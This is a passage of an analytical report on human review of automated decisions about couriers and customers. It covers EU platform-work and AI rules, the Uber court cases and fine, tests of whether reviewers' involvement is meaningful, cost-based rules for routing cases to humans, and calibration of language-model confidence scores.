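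The European Commission can now take late governments to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine them. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for its delay over a directive on whistle-blowers, according to Human Rights Watch. Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are delaying in the hope that the EU will weaken the Directive, since employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of it.

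### The AI Act's rule on oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough), disregard or override a result, and stop the system.

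Annex III lists high-risk uses, including software that manages workers by deciding on promotion or termination, allocating tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, or monitoring and evaluating performance. The courier's fraud software would therefore probably be covered, but an AI agent that handles refunds for a shop generally would not.

Article 14 doesn't require a person to take any particular decision about a worker. A system could meet the article's design requirements and still block accounts automatically, provided the people overseeing it could understand and reverse what it did. Article 14 helps the courier mainly in combination with the Directive, since a reviewer who must take the decision will do it better if the software shows her why it flagged him.

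The EU has postponed these rules for systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027, a date already in the draft described in Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. According to the preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), technical standards were late and national authorities were set up slowly, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. For at least a year, then, companies in the four countries that have transposed the Directive will have to put a person in charge of blocking accounts, but Article 14 will not require them to buy software designed for that person.

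### Rules outside the EU

Britain has moved towards review on request. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles. Companies may now generally take significant decisions by software alone if they tell people about them, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, which could again matter for a block based on a selfie. A decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*, anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. A platform could therefore let software block a courier in London for suspicious logins and review the block only if he objects, but it couldn't do that in Milan if Italy has transposed Article 10(5) faithfully.

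Seattle's App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance, which took effect in January 2025, normally requires a platform to give a worker 14 days' notice before deactivating an account, with the reasons and the records behind them. A person must review the deactivation. The notice period doesn't apply to egregious misconduct. The notice probably helps an honest courier more than a fast appeal would, because he can send in his new selfie while he is still earning. But a dishonest courier may also be able to work for two more weeks, unless the platform can show that his misconduct was egregious.

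Australia differs in giving the review to an outside body. Since February 2025, certain platform workers have been able to challenge an unfair deactivation at the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, which can order the platform to reopen the account. The tribunal has no reason to defend the platform's software, but it is slower than an internal review and generally open only to people who have worked through the platform regularly for at least six months.

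The ILO adopted its convention on platform work, Convention No. 193, in June 2026. It doesn't help couriers yet, because it isn't in force and will bind only countries that ratify it. Human Rights Watch has called on EU governments to do so.

### What appeal figures can and can't show

Where the law requires human review only on request, the number of people who appeal and the number who win are an obvious but easily misread measure of how well the arrangement works.

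Appeals can be expected to succeed often even when the software is fairly accurate, because the people who appeal aren't a random sample of those blocked. An honest courier has every reason to object, while someone who rented out his account may not bother, or may not want anyone to look more closely. So if a platform blocks 1,000 couriers, 100 of them appeal, and it reinstates 80, it doesn't follow that 80% of all the blocks were wrong.

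If the reviewers got all 100 appeals right, the platform knows that 80 blocks were wrong and 20 were right. It knows nothing about the other 900. If all of those were justified, the error rate is 8%. If none were, it is 98%. In general, where *A* is the share of blocked people who appeal and *R* is the share of appeals that succeed, the share of wrongful blocks lies between

*A* × *R* and *A* × *R* + (1 − *A*).

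With few appeals, that range is so wide that the reversal rate is very weak evidence of the software's accuracy. If half of all wrongly blocked couriers appeal, 80 successful appeals imply 160 wrongful blocks, an error rate of 16%. If only one in ten appeals, the published reversal rate would be the same, but the 80 successful appeals would imply 800 wrongful blocks, an error rate of 80%.

These figures also don't measure the software's overall accuracy. If it screened 100,000 accounts to produce those 1,000 blocks, the 160 wrongful blocks are 0.16% of its decisions. Bad accounts that it missed don't appear in appeal figures.

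A low reversal rate may mean that the blocks were justified, or that the reviewers confirmed whatever the software had decided. The rate can also fall because the procedure has improved. If a platform replaces a ten-page form with a single button, more people will appeal, including more with weak cases. The share of successful appeals may then drop even though more honest couriers get their accounts back. So a platform shouldn't give its reviewers a target for the reversal rate.

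The remedy is to review some of the accounts whose owners didn't appeal. Suppose the platform has someone carefully review 100 of the 900, chosen at random, and finds nine wrongful blocks. That suggests about 81 wrongful blocks among all 900. Adding the 80 it already knew about gives an error rate of about 16%. With a sample this small, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 12% to 23%, but that range is far narrower than 8% to 98%. The platform can also reopen the nine accounts, whose owners had given up or never knew they could appeal.

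### Four decisions put to the test

The refund and the courier's block are fairly easy to classify. Other decisions are harder because the criteria conflict or the law classifies them differently.

| Decision | Harm from one mistake | Can a later correction repair it? | Can the person contest it? | What the criteria suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not offering a courier a job | Small, but it adds up | Hardly | Rarely, since he doesn't see it | Software decides, a person audits the pattern |
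| Setting the price of a job | Small, but it adds up | Yes, with back pay | Partly, since he sees only his own price | The same, with review on request |
| Refusing a €60 refund | Small | Yes | Easily | Review on request |
| Blocking a courier for a day | Moderate | Only with compensation | Too late to prevent it | A person decides |

**Task allocation** is the hardest case for the criteria because they conflict. One missed job costs a few euros, which is a reason not to involve a person. But a courier can't contest a decision he never sees, and a small bias repeated 30 times a day could cost him a large part of his income. The Directive deals with this mostly through information and audits. Platforms must disclose the main factors their software uses and the weight of each. At least every two years, they must also evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, and involve workers' representatives.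 A faulty ranking could reduce a courier's income throughout those two years, so a platform could run a simpler check every week, for example by comparing the offers made to couriers with similar ratings in the same district.

If the software ranks a courier so low that he gets no offers, he is effectively blocked even though his account is open. The preamble counts limits on access to jobs as restrictions, so a person should have taken that decision. The Directive gives no figure for when low priority becomes a block. A courier would have a good argument if he received 5% of his usual offers for a week, but a weak one if he received 80%.

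Prices are similar, except that the worker sees the result and the platform can correct a mistake with money. It would make little sense for a person to approve the price of every delivery. Refusing to pay for finished work is more serious, because the courier has already done his part. The Directive entitles him to written reasons at once, but it doesn't list refusal of payment among the decisions that a person must always take. I think a platform that withholds a month's earnings over suspected fraud would struggle to argue that this is less harmful than a short suspension, so the "equivalent detriment" rule should apply. For a disputed €4 waiting fee, review on request is enough.

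Article 22 will give little help to a customer whose refund the agent has refused. Losing €60 is annoying but probably doesn't "similarly significantly" affect most people, and the refusal doesn't cancel any right to a refund that she has under consumer law. The criteria don't require a person to make this decision either, provided she can reach one afterwards. If she writes back and the same agent repeats its answer, she can't really contest the refusal. A person should decide two kinds of case from the start: very large sums, and claims involving something the returns policy wasn't written to cover, such as the customer who cut her hand on the broken blender.

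Review on request fails most clearly with the one-day block. A platform that has two weeks to answer will usually do so long after the block has ended. The review can then clear the courier's record and perhaps get him a day's pay, but it can't prevent any of the harm. The same is true of any decision whose effects end before the review does, however small the loss.

Still, a one-day block is not a catastrophe, and requiring a person for every short block is expensive. Uber's three-day threshold in Colorado reflects that view, whereas the Directive requires a person for blocks of any length. I find the Directive's rule easier to defend, mainly because a minimum length would encourage platforms to let software impose repeated blocks just below it. But the rule will protect couriers only if platforms hire enough reviewers to give each case some thought. A reviewer with 30 seconds per file will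 satisfy the wording of Article 10(5) but catch few mistakes.

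## When human involvement is real and when it is nominal

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only if no person had a meaningful part in a decision, so it matters whether a reviewer who spends 30 seconds on a file has really taken the decision. This gives platforms a reason to have someone click "confirm" and call the result a human decision. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), quotes joint guidelines from the EU's privacy authorities, under which a company can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement" and oversight must be more than a token gesture.

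The EDPS calls oversight meaningful if it is active and improves the system's decisions. That is a sensible goal for a company, but it doesn't work well as a legal test, and the EDPS says its paper offers no legal interpretation. A reviewer who studies a courier's file for 20 minutes and reaches the wrong conclusion has plainly made the decision herself, though she hasn't improved it. If she confirms a flag without reading the file, the software has made the decision, even when the flag is correct.

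### Five conditions

**Authority.** The reviewer must be able to change the outcome in practice as well as on paper. When England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Advisers in Polish job centres had the power to correct an algorithm's profile of a jobseeker, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited corrections. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, one trainer told advisers not to make corrections because the ministry would check them. A platform can create the same problem by requiring a manager's signature to clear a courier but not to block one.

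**Competence.** The reviewer needs to understand the work she is judging and, at least in outline, how the software produces its scores and how often it is wrong. In the example of the 10,000 courier accounts, a platform could truthfully tell her either that the software is right about 98% of the time or that seven in ten of the couriers it flags are honest. She will probably read the files very differently depending on which she hears.

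Reviewers need access to the facts of a case. The Dutch draft advises companies to let them consider information that the algorithm doesn't use. In one of its examples, software marks a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late, but the reviewer sees that he had a dentist's appointment. If a reviewer checking a courier's case sees only "fraud score: 85", she has no basis for disagreeing. She would need the two pictures, the login history and a way to ask the courier about his new phone.

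The draft sets no minimum review time because the right amount depends on the decision, but it warns against daily quotas. It cites research on content moderators who had only a few seconds for each post. The researcher concluded that the company employed them partly to give the impression of human agency where there was very little.

Human involvement is nominal when a reviewer confirms every score above 80, because the reviewer is only applying the software's threshold by hand. The draft describes a better arrangement at a delivery company's complaints department. Software selects complaints about couriers by the customer's star rating, and a person then judges whether each one is specific and serious, since a vague complaint may be an attempt to harass the courier.

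A serious failure on any one of these can make the others useless. For example, an expert who has an hour per file but no authority to clear anyone cannot change the decision.

### The Amsterdam cases

Drivers have challenged Uber's human reviews in court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) describes a case that the App Drivers & Couriers Union brought in October 2020 for three drivers from the UK and one from Lisbon. Uber had removed them for alleged fraud, in one case after its systems detected irregular trips. The drivers argued that an algorithm had dismissed them.

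Uber replied that the software only flagged cases. A specialist team then investigated, and Uber deactivated a driver only if two employees agreed. In March 2021 the District Court accepted this account and found that none of the dismissals was solely automated. It also held that a temporary block had no lasting effect and so fell outside Article 22.

The court's main evidence about the reviews was Uber's description of its own procedure, which the drivers could not easily challenge because they had never seen the team at work. The description included a rule that two people must agree, but how much protection such a rule gives depends on how they reach their decisions. Suppose two reviewers must agree before the platform in the earlier example blocks any of the 198 honest couriers it flagged. They will wrongly block about two if they judge independently and each is right nine times in ten,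 but all 198 if both simply accept the score.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion on 4 April 2023. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court rejected Uber's reliance on a "human in the loop" because it found that the reviews were only a symbolic act. WageIndicator's *April 2023* records that Uber notified the drivers of its fraud finding without any personal contact. The law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* treats the ruling as guidance on what genuine involvement should include.

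Uber had a team and a procedure, but it couldn't convince the appeal judges that its employees had done anything substantial in the cases before the court. Contact with the drivers would have been good evidence. If an employee had asked a driver about the irregular trips and weighed his answer, Uber could have shown the judges the exchange.

The drivers won the right to information but did not get their jobs back. They had asked Uber to explain how it used their personal data, and the court held that Uber couldn't cite trade secrets to withhold what they needed to understand the decisions. In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber still hadn't complied. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, the union's own account, reports that €4,000 would accrue for each further day. The October ruling concerned two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal,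 so the finding that human review was symbolic shouldn't be read as a victory for all four.

The Court of Appeal decided two other cases on the same day. In one, drivers sought information about how Uber matches them with passengers, sets prices and calculates ratings. WageIndicator notes that six of them had also lost their accounts over alleged fraud or other harmful conduct. The other case was against Ola, a rival ride-hailing company. In 2021 the District Court had found that one of Ola's decisions was solely automated, because its software deducted money from drivers' earnings without human involvement. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), writes that the appeal court largely granted the drivers' requests for information in all three cases.

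#### The default judgment

In a separate judgment that became public in April 2021, the District Court ordered Uber to reinstate five British drivers and one Dutch driver, whom it had removed through decisions "based solely on automated processing, including profiling", according to IAPP's *Uber should reinstate drivers removed by automated process, court says*. Uber hadn't appeared in court. It said it had learned of the case only the week before and called the judgment "automatic and not considered".

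When a defendant doesn't appear, a Dutch court normally grants the claim unless it looks unlawful or unfounded. The default judgment against Uber is poor evidence of how the company reviewed drivers, because nobody presented or tested its account.

### The €825 million fine

On 21 August 2026, the Dutch authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 over decisions made with no human reviewer. According to its announcement, quoted in *When the Algorithm Fires You* (Paganini, 2026), Uber's software tracked drivers' behaviour and customer reviews, and automatically deactivated accounts when it detected suspected fraud or reviews that were too low. Those blocks were temporary, but drivers whose reviews stayed low lost their accounts permanently. The authority also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about these automated decisions. The authority says Uber has since stopped the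 violations.

According to the announcement, this happened between 2018 and 2022. Some accounts give other dates, such as the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Uber Fined €825 Million for Automated Driver Account Suspensions Without Due Process* (2026), which has 2020 to 2022. The number of drivers affected is unknown. The figure of 171 in press reports is the number of French drivers behind the original complaint, as PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports.

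CNIL, the French regulator that received that complaint and worked with the Dutch authority, lists the types of block in *Automated decisions* (2026). Suspected fraud led to automated temporary blocks, and low ratings led to both temporary and permanent ones. The list does not include permanent blocks for fraud. Uber said its specialist team made those decisions, but the Court of Appeal had found the team's involvement symbolic. The fine therefore shows what having no reviewer can cost a company, but it gives little indication of how much a reviewer must do.

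Uber disputes the finding on permanent blocks. In Reuters' *Netherlands* (2026), it says that suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations, which humans reviewed. DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026) reports a weaker claim, that Uber *no longer* deactivates drivers permanently by automation alone. Only the weaker claim is compatible with the authority's findings about 2018 to 2022. Uber also points to its current safeguards and appeals process, but these aren't evidence of whether anyone reviewed a driver's low ratings in 2019.

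The argument that suspensions were brief is more promising for Uber, since a short block may not affect a driver significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. The District Court accepted much the same argument in 2021. The authority stressed that drivers lost their Uber income while the block lasted. The authority's view seems better for a full-time driver blocked for a week, but a ten-minute block would be a much weaker basis for a fine.

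Sterling (2026), in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, dates the decision to 17 August. Uber has appealed, according to PPC Land, so the fine isn't final. Uber is still contesting the same authority's fines from 2023 and 2024. The new fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, less than half the 4% maximum.

### When the score is already the decision

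A person can carry out the last step in a process without making the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave her only a general explanation and argued that the bank had made the decision.

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-634/21 that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to a Dutch parliamentary paper, this holds even if a person takes the final decision.

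The Court wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as an Article 22 decision, the woman could demand the required explanation from the bank, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, but not from SCHUFA, which did.

The courier could face the same gap if his platform bought its fraud scores from an outside company. If the platform's reviewers almost always followed those scores, the outside company could itself be making the decision about him. It would then need one of Article 22's exceptions and would have to explain how it scored him. If the platform calculates the score itself, it is responsible either way, and SCHUFA mainly weakens the defence that a reviewer clicked "confirm".

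An obvious measure of how "strongly" reviewers rely on the software is how often they agree with it. In SCHUFA, the evidence was that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. But frequent agreement, like a low reversal rate on appeal, may only mean that the software is usually right.

A better measure of a reviewer's involvement is whether she would have decided differently if the same file had come with a different score. To test this, the platform can copy old files, give some copies a score of 85 and others a score of 40, and ask reviewers to decide them without real consequences. If their decisions follow the score rather than the contents of the file, the score in effect determines the outcome. Police in Durham, England, used software that rated suspects' risk of reoffending and left the final decision to officers, who frequently followed the rating. Where people rely that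 heavily on a recommendation, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) wants organisations to treat the system as if it were deciding on its own.

SCHUFA is difficult to apply to fraud checks. If only flagged couriers get a review, every block depends partly on the score, since nobody with a low score can be blocked. If that counted as strong reliance, almost any fraud review would be an automated decision, however careful the reviewer. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) avoids this result for public bodies in its advice on automated risk selection. Under that advice, they may let software select cases for a meaningful human assessment without a specific law, provided they have first examined and dealt with the risk of discrimination.

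The same reasoning should apply to a courier platform if the flag only opens a file, but it fails if the flag also suspends the courier's account before anyone reads the file.

### What a platform would have to show

The GDPR requires companies to be able to show that they comply with its principles, so a platform that reviews decisions carefully but keeps no records is taking a risk. For example, the Dutch tax office (Belastingdienst), in its response to the data protection authority's findings, reports a concern that human intervention after automated selection wasn't always meaningful, or that the office hadn't yet been able to prove it was.

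For a blocked courier, four kinds of record would be most useful.

The **instructions to reviewers** show what they may consider and when they may clear someone. An instruction to "confirm unless there is clear evidence of error" makes the software's answer the default, while a requirement to name the facts supporting a block makes the reviewer look for them. Training material and bonus rules also matter, since a written power to override the software means little if using it lowers the reviewer's pay.

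**Time per case** is easy to record, but an average can mislead. An average of three minutes for the 278 flagged couriers could come from 250 files closed in 30 seconds each and 28 that took about 25 minutes each. The platform should therefore produce the whole distribution, along with the time spent on the disputed file. These records show only how long a file was open, and the reviewer may not have been working on it the whole time.

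When reviewers overturn some of the software's flags, they show that they can and do disagree with it. The platform should be able to produce records of flagged couriers whom reviewers cleared as well as those they blocked, with the reasons. If its reviewers have confirmed 5,000 flags in a row, the platform will struggle to argue that they had a real choice, unless it can also show that the software is exceptionally accurate.

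**Contact with the worker** was the missing record in the 2023 case. It should come before the decision, and the reviewer should address the worker's answer. A standard message saying "we have reviewed your account" proves very little. Contact warns a dishonest courier, and an honest one may find the questions intrusive. It also adds little when the facts are beyond dispute. But when a case depends on why a courier changed phones, a decision made without asking him is hard to defend.

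### Checklists and tests

A company can check its oversight by answering questions about how it has designed the process, or by measuring what its reviewers do. The Dutch draft, which is by its own description "not a checklist", contains long lists of questions, such as whether reviewers may override the algorithm and whether they have a daily minimum. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Netherlands* (2025), the final guidance of July 2025 also calls for ongoing monitoring, including of override rates (the share of reviewed decisions that reviewers change). The authority's press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), presents the guidance as practical help for organisations.

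A checklist of questions takes little effort, and a company can answer it before the software has harmed anyone. An afternoon is enough to find out, for example, that the review screen has no button for clearing a courier. But the answers describe how the company meant the process to work. Uber's 2021 description of its process, with a specialist team and two employees who had to agree, would have satisfied most checklists.

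The draft also suggests several ways of testing reviewers at work.

| Test | What the platform does | Why the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Counts how often reviewers change the software's proposal | The rate also depends on how good the software is |
| Planted errors | Slips in cases with a deliberately wrong flag | Reviewers may learn to spot them |
| Deciding without the software | Has reviewers judge some cases before seeing its output | They may take more care than usual |
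| Mixed files | Adds random unflagged people to the queue | Bad accounts are rare, so it needs many files |

The override rate is the easiest measure to collect and probably the easiest to misread. A reviewer who is right nine times in ten would clear about 186 of the 278 flagged couriers, an override rate of 67%. If the platform improved its software so that it still flagged the 80 bad accounts but only four honest ones, the same reviewer, working just as carefully, would clear about 12 of the 84, or 14%. Eight of those 12 would be bad accounts cleared by mistake. A regulator that demanded a minimum override rate would encourage such mistakes. The draft more sensibly treats the rate as a starting point for investigation.

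Planted errors are a clearer test, because the platform knows what the reviewer should have done. It can invent 20 honest couriers, give them high fraud scores and add them to the queue without putting anyone's income at risk. If reviewers clear 18 of the 20, their true clearance rate on such cases is likely between 68% and 99%. If they clear two, it is likely between 1% and 32%. Twenty cases are too few to measure accuracy well, but they are enough to tell an attentive team from one that confirms everything. The invented cases need to be as difficult as real ones, because a courier whose two photos are identical is easy to clear.

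Testing can also make oversight worse. According to the draft, monitoring may discourage reviewers from questioning the algorithm. This happened in the Polish job centres, where the system recorded every correction and staff feared punishment. A platform can reduce this risk by reporting results for the whole team and by treating wrongful confirmations as seriously as wrongful overrides.

Checklists and tests can't establish what happened in an individual courier's case. A team that gets 18 of 20 planted cases right may still have confirmed the block on his account without opening the file. If he goes to court, the platform will need a record of his case that shows what the reviewer looked at, what he told her and why she didn't believe him.

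## How cases are chosen for human review

A routing rule determines which cases go to a person and which the AI decides alone, and a basic rule needs only four numbers. The time a reviewer can give each case depends on how many she receives.

Let *p* be the chance that the AI's decision is wrong, *q* the chance that the decision is still wrong after review, *L* the loss from a wrong decision, and *r* the cost of the review, including any harm from the delay. Without a review, the expected loss is *Lp*. With one, it is *Lq* + *r*. A review therefore pays when

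*L*(*p* − *q*) > *r*, which is the same as *p* > *q* + *r*/*L*.

Suppose a review costs $2 and leaves 5% of decisions wrong. If a wrong refund decision costs $40, *r*/*L* is 0.05, so a review is worth its cost when the AI's chance of being wrong exceeds 0.10. If a wrongful block costs a courier $3,000, *r*/*L* is less than 0.001 and the threshold is about 0.051.

| | Refund (*L* = $40) | Block (*L* = $3,000) |
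|---|---|---|
| Review costs $2, reviewer wrong 5% of the time | 0.100 | 0.051 |
| Review costs $1 instead | 0.075 | 0.050 |
| Reviewer wrong 2.5% of the time instead | 0.075 | 0.026 |
| Review costs $8 because the queue is long | 0.250 | 0.053 |

For refunds, halving the cost of a review helps exactly as much as halving the reviewer's error rate. For blocks, the cost hardly matters. Even a $50 review would raise the threshold only to 0.067. What limits the value of reviewing a grave decision is the reviewer's own accuracy, so a platform would do better to give her more time and information than to make her cheaper. (How accurate reviewers are in practice is a question for experiments.)

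If *p* is smaller than *q*, a review makes matters worse even if it costs nothing. The software left 9,722 of the 10,000 courier accounts unflagged, and 20 of those were bad. If a reviewer who is right nine times in ten checked all 9,722 and acted on her judgements, she would catch 18 bad accounts but block about 970 honest couriers.

The formula gives every mistake the same cost, so it needs adjusting for the flagged couriers, about 71% of whom were honest. If a wrongful block costs $3,000 and a missed bad account costs $7,500, reviewing one flag avoids about $1,920 of expected harm from wrongful blocks (0.71 × 0.9 × 3,000) but adds about $220 from bad accounts cleared by mistake (0.29 × 0.1 × 7,500). The net benefit is roughly $1,700 per review.

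The choice of *L* again depends on whose losses the platform counts. If it counted only the $60 it might spend on recruiting a replacement courier, the threshold for blocks would be 0.083, and the software would decide many cases that are worth reviewing when *L* is $3,000. For blocks in the EU, the Platform Work Directive requires a person to make the decision regardless of the result of this calculation, but the calculation can still help a platform decide which cases to spend the most time on.

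### When there are more cases than reviewers

A company may not have enough staff to review every case that is worth reviewing under the cost rule. Forty reviewers with six productive hours each have 14,400 minutes a day. At three minutes per case they can check 4,800 cases, and at ten minutes only 1,440. On a day with a million chats, even 4,800 is less than half a percent of the total.

When reviewers have a fixed number of minutes each day, the company should rank cases by expected gain per reviewer minute, which is *L*(*p* − *q*) divided by the review time, and work down the list until time runs out. In the five invented cases below, the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time.

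| Case | *p* | *L* | Minutes | Expected gain | Gain per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block based on a blurry selfie | 0.20 | $3,000 | 10 | $450 | $45.00 |
| Refund claim for a $400 order | 0.15 | $400 | 8 | $40 | $5.00 |
| Refund claim with contradictory photos | 0.30 | $40 | 3 | $10 | $3.33 |
| Block with strong evidence | 0.06 | $3,000 | 10 | $30 | $3.00 |
| Ordinary refund claim | 0.12 | $40 | 3 | $2.80 | $0.93 |

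The doubtful $40 refund is reviewed before the well-supported block, although a wrongful block does 75 times as much harm. The ordinary refund claim passes the cost rule because 0.12 is above the threshold of 0.10, but reviewers may not get to it. If they run out of time for the day at cases worth $3 per minute, a three-minute review has to gain at least $9, which raises the threshold for a $40 refund to 0.275.

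A company that ranks cases this way will almost always give customers with small claims the AI's answer. That may be the best use of its reviewers, but it becomes more important that those customers can get a human review when they ask for one.

The company can also choose how long reviewers spend on each case. Suppose a three-minute review leaves 10% of decisions wrong and a ten-minute review leaves 5% wrong. On a $40 refund, the seven extra minutes save $2 on average, or about 29 cents a minute. On a block, they save $150, or about $21 a minute. The company should therefore review refunds quickly and spend longer on blocks, which reviewers could not do if every case counted equally toward a single hourly target.

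Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, tested this kind of ranking on eye photographs that doctors use to diagnose damage from diabetes. They ranked the photographs by how far the expected human error exceeded the algorithm's, and gave the algorithm those where it had the greatest advantage. Doctors alone were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the algorithm alone about 4%. Dividing the photographs between them reduced the error to about 3.5%.

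Part of the improvement came from the algorithm's uneven performance, since it made no errors on roughly 40% of the photographs and many on a small group of others. The rest came from using the doctors' freed time to have several of them judge the same difficult photograph. The result suggests that a company can have reasons to keep reviewers even when its software outperforms them on average. But the size of the gain may be quite different in service work, because the doctors and the algorithm saw the same photographs, whereas a reviewer of a blocked account can also ask the courier a question.

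### Queues change the threshold

The thresholds for review in the table were higher when the queue was long, because each added case makes everyone behind it wait longer. They rose steeply for refunds but barely for blocks. A sensible rule would therefore drop most refund reviews on a busy day and keep nearly all reviews of blocks.

Many platforms use fixed thresholds to choose which posts people review. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes the usual method. Software removes posts whose expected harm is above an upper threshold, keeps those below a lower one, and sends the rest to a person. The paper cites Facebook's 2023 figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer each month. With fixed thresholds, reviewers fall behind when borderline posts are common or staff are few, and on quiet days they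 have spare time they could have spent on less obvious cases.

Fixed thresholds can also pick the wrong cases. Some types of post are harmless on average but include a few that are very harmful. A human reviewer could find those few, but a threshold based on the average would never send posts of that type for review. Lykouris and Weng instead compare the loss a review could prevent with the delay it would cause, which they estimate from the number of similar posts already waiting. In their simulations, this method did substantially better than rules that ignored the queue.

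Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out when to send a language model's answers to human experts. In their main experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.25 for a review. They assume the experts are always right, so without a queue the best policy would send them any answer with less than a 75% chance of being correct. But each waiting case also adds a penalty of 0.03 per time step, and the experts finish a case in only about a third of the steps. The best policy therefore never sends them an answer with more than about a 69% chance of being correct, even when no other cases are waiting, and this limit falls as the queue grows.

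#### Deciding when to use the chatbot at all

A routing rule can also keep the human queue short by adjusting how much the company uses the AI. *Learning When to Automate* (Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet, 2026) models a service desk where requests of several types arrive one at a time. A chatbot tries first, and the company chooses how much to spend on it. Requests that the chatbot can't resolve go to a single human agent, who has a separate queue for each type. At the start, the company doesn't know how often the chatbot succeeds with each type or how fast the agent works.

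The rule uses the chatbot for a request when the product of three quantities reaches a set level: the number of similar requests waiting, the chatbot's estimated success rate, and a weight for the harm of leaving such requests unresolved. Otherwise the request goes to the agent, who works on the queue with the largest combination of length, weight and estimated speed. When there is little data on a rate, the rule uses an optimistic estimate so that the company keeps trying the option and learns how good it is.

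Montanari and colleagues prove that the rule's extra cost, compared with the best policy of someone who knew all the rates from the start, grows roughly with the square root of the number of requests. Quadrupling the requests only about doubles the extra cost, so the extra cost per request shrinks. The backlog also grows more slowly than the number of requests. In simulations with five invented request types, the rule did better than always using the chatbot, never using it, or relying on plain averages instead of the optimistic estimates.

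The proof relies on strong assumptions. The chatbot's success rate must rise linearly with spending, which is why the rule only turns the chatbot fully on or off. The agent's chance of finishing a request can't depend on how long she has already worked on it, and there must be some spare capacity overall.

The guarantee also holds only in the long run. With the setting used in the proof and 10,000 requests, the rule would not activate a chatbot that solves 82% of one simulated type of request until about 53 requests of that type were waiting. For a type with a lower weight, of which the chatbot solves 25%, the rule would not activate it until about 444 were waiting. Few customers would accept such a backlog, and few companies would want it, since the model includes a charge for the chatbot but treats the agent's time as already paid for, whereas Alibaba paid its workers per chat.

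The model also assumes that the company can see when the chatbot has failed. If a customer gives up after a wrongful refusal, the request would look resolved. The rule can therefore help a company divide the workload, but it can't find mistakes that the chatbot makes with confidence.

### How confident is the model, and how often is it right?

The cost rule depends on *p*, which companies have to estimate from the AI's confidence score. The rule works only if that score is calibrated, meaning, for example, that the AI is right in 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence.

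Researchers usually measure the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy by expected calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. If a model assigns 90% confidence to 600 answers and gets 84% of them right, and assigns 70% to another 400 and gets 73% right, its calibration error is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 3, or 4.8 percentage points.

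The simplest way to get a confidence score from a language model is to ask for one. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88%, but only 79% of the answers were correct. The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. When asked to guess someone's age at death to within a year, they gave an average confidence of 34%, when the true chance of being right was just under 10%. Models trained to reason step by step were much better calibrated on the age questions than ordinary chat models, with an error of about 4 points instead of 15. Newer models may be better calibrated, but a company can't assume this of the model it uses.

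Overconfidence on hard cases is the worst kind for a routing rule, because those are the cases it is meant to find.

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that tools for gathering evidence, such as web search, systematically make AI agents overconfident. A refund agent that finds an outdated returns policy might likewise report high confidence. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also finds that agents' stated confidence consistently exceeds their success rate. It concludes that, without recalibration, the scores are useful for ranking cases but not as probabilities.

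Another method is to ask a model the same question many times and count how often its answers agree. If 18 of 20 attempts recommend a refund, the score is 90%. Saketos and colleagues tested this with Alibaba's small Qwen models. It worked fairly well on school mathematics. On medical exam questions, when all 20 answers agreed, one model was right only 79% of the time and a smaller one 68%. Agreement measures consistency, so a model that misreads a returns policy the same way every time will get a perfect score.

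Developers can also train an agent to report more accurate confidence scores by rewarding confidence that matches the outcome. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) found that this made stated confidence a usable early warning of failure without reducing the agent's success rate. The agent became better at recognising which tasks would fail, but not at recognising which attempts at the same task would fail. The tests used small models in simulated text environments, and a trial on a shopping task was inconclusive.

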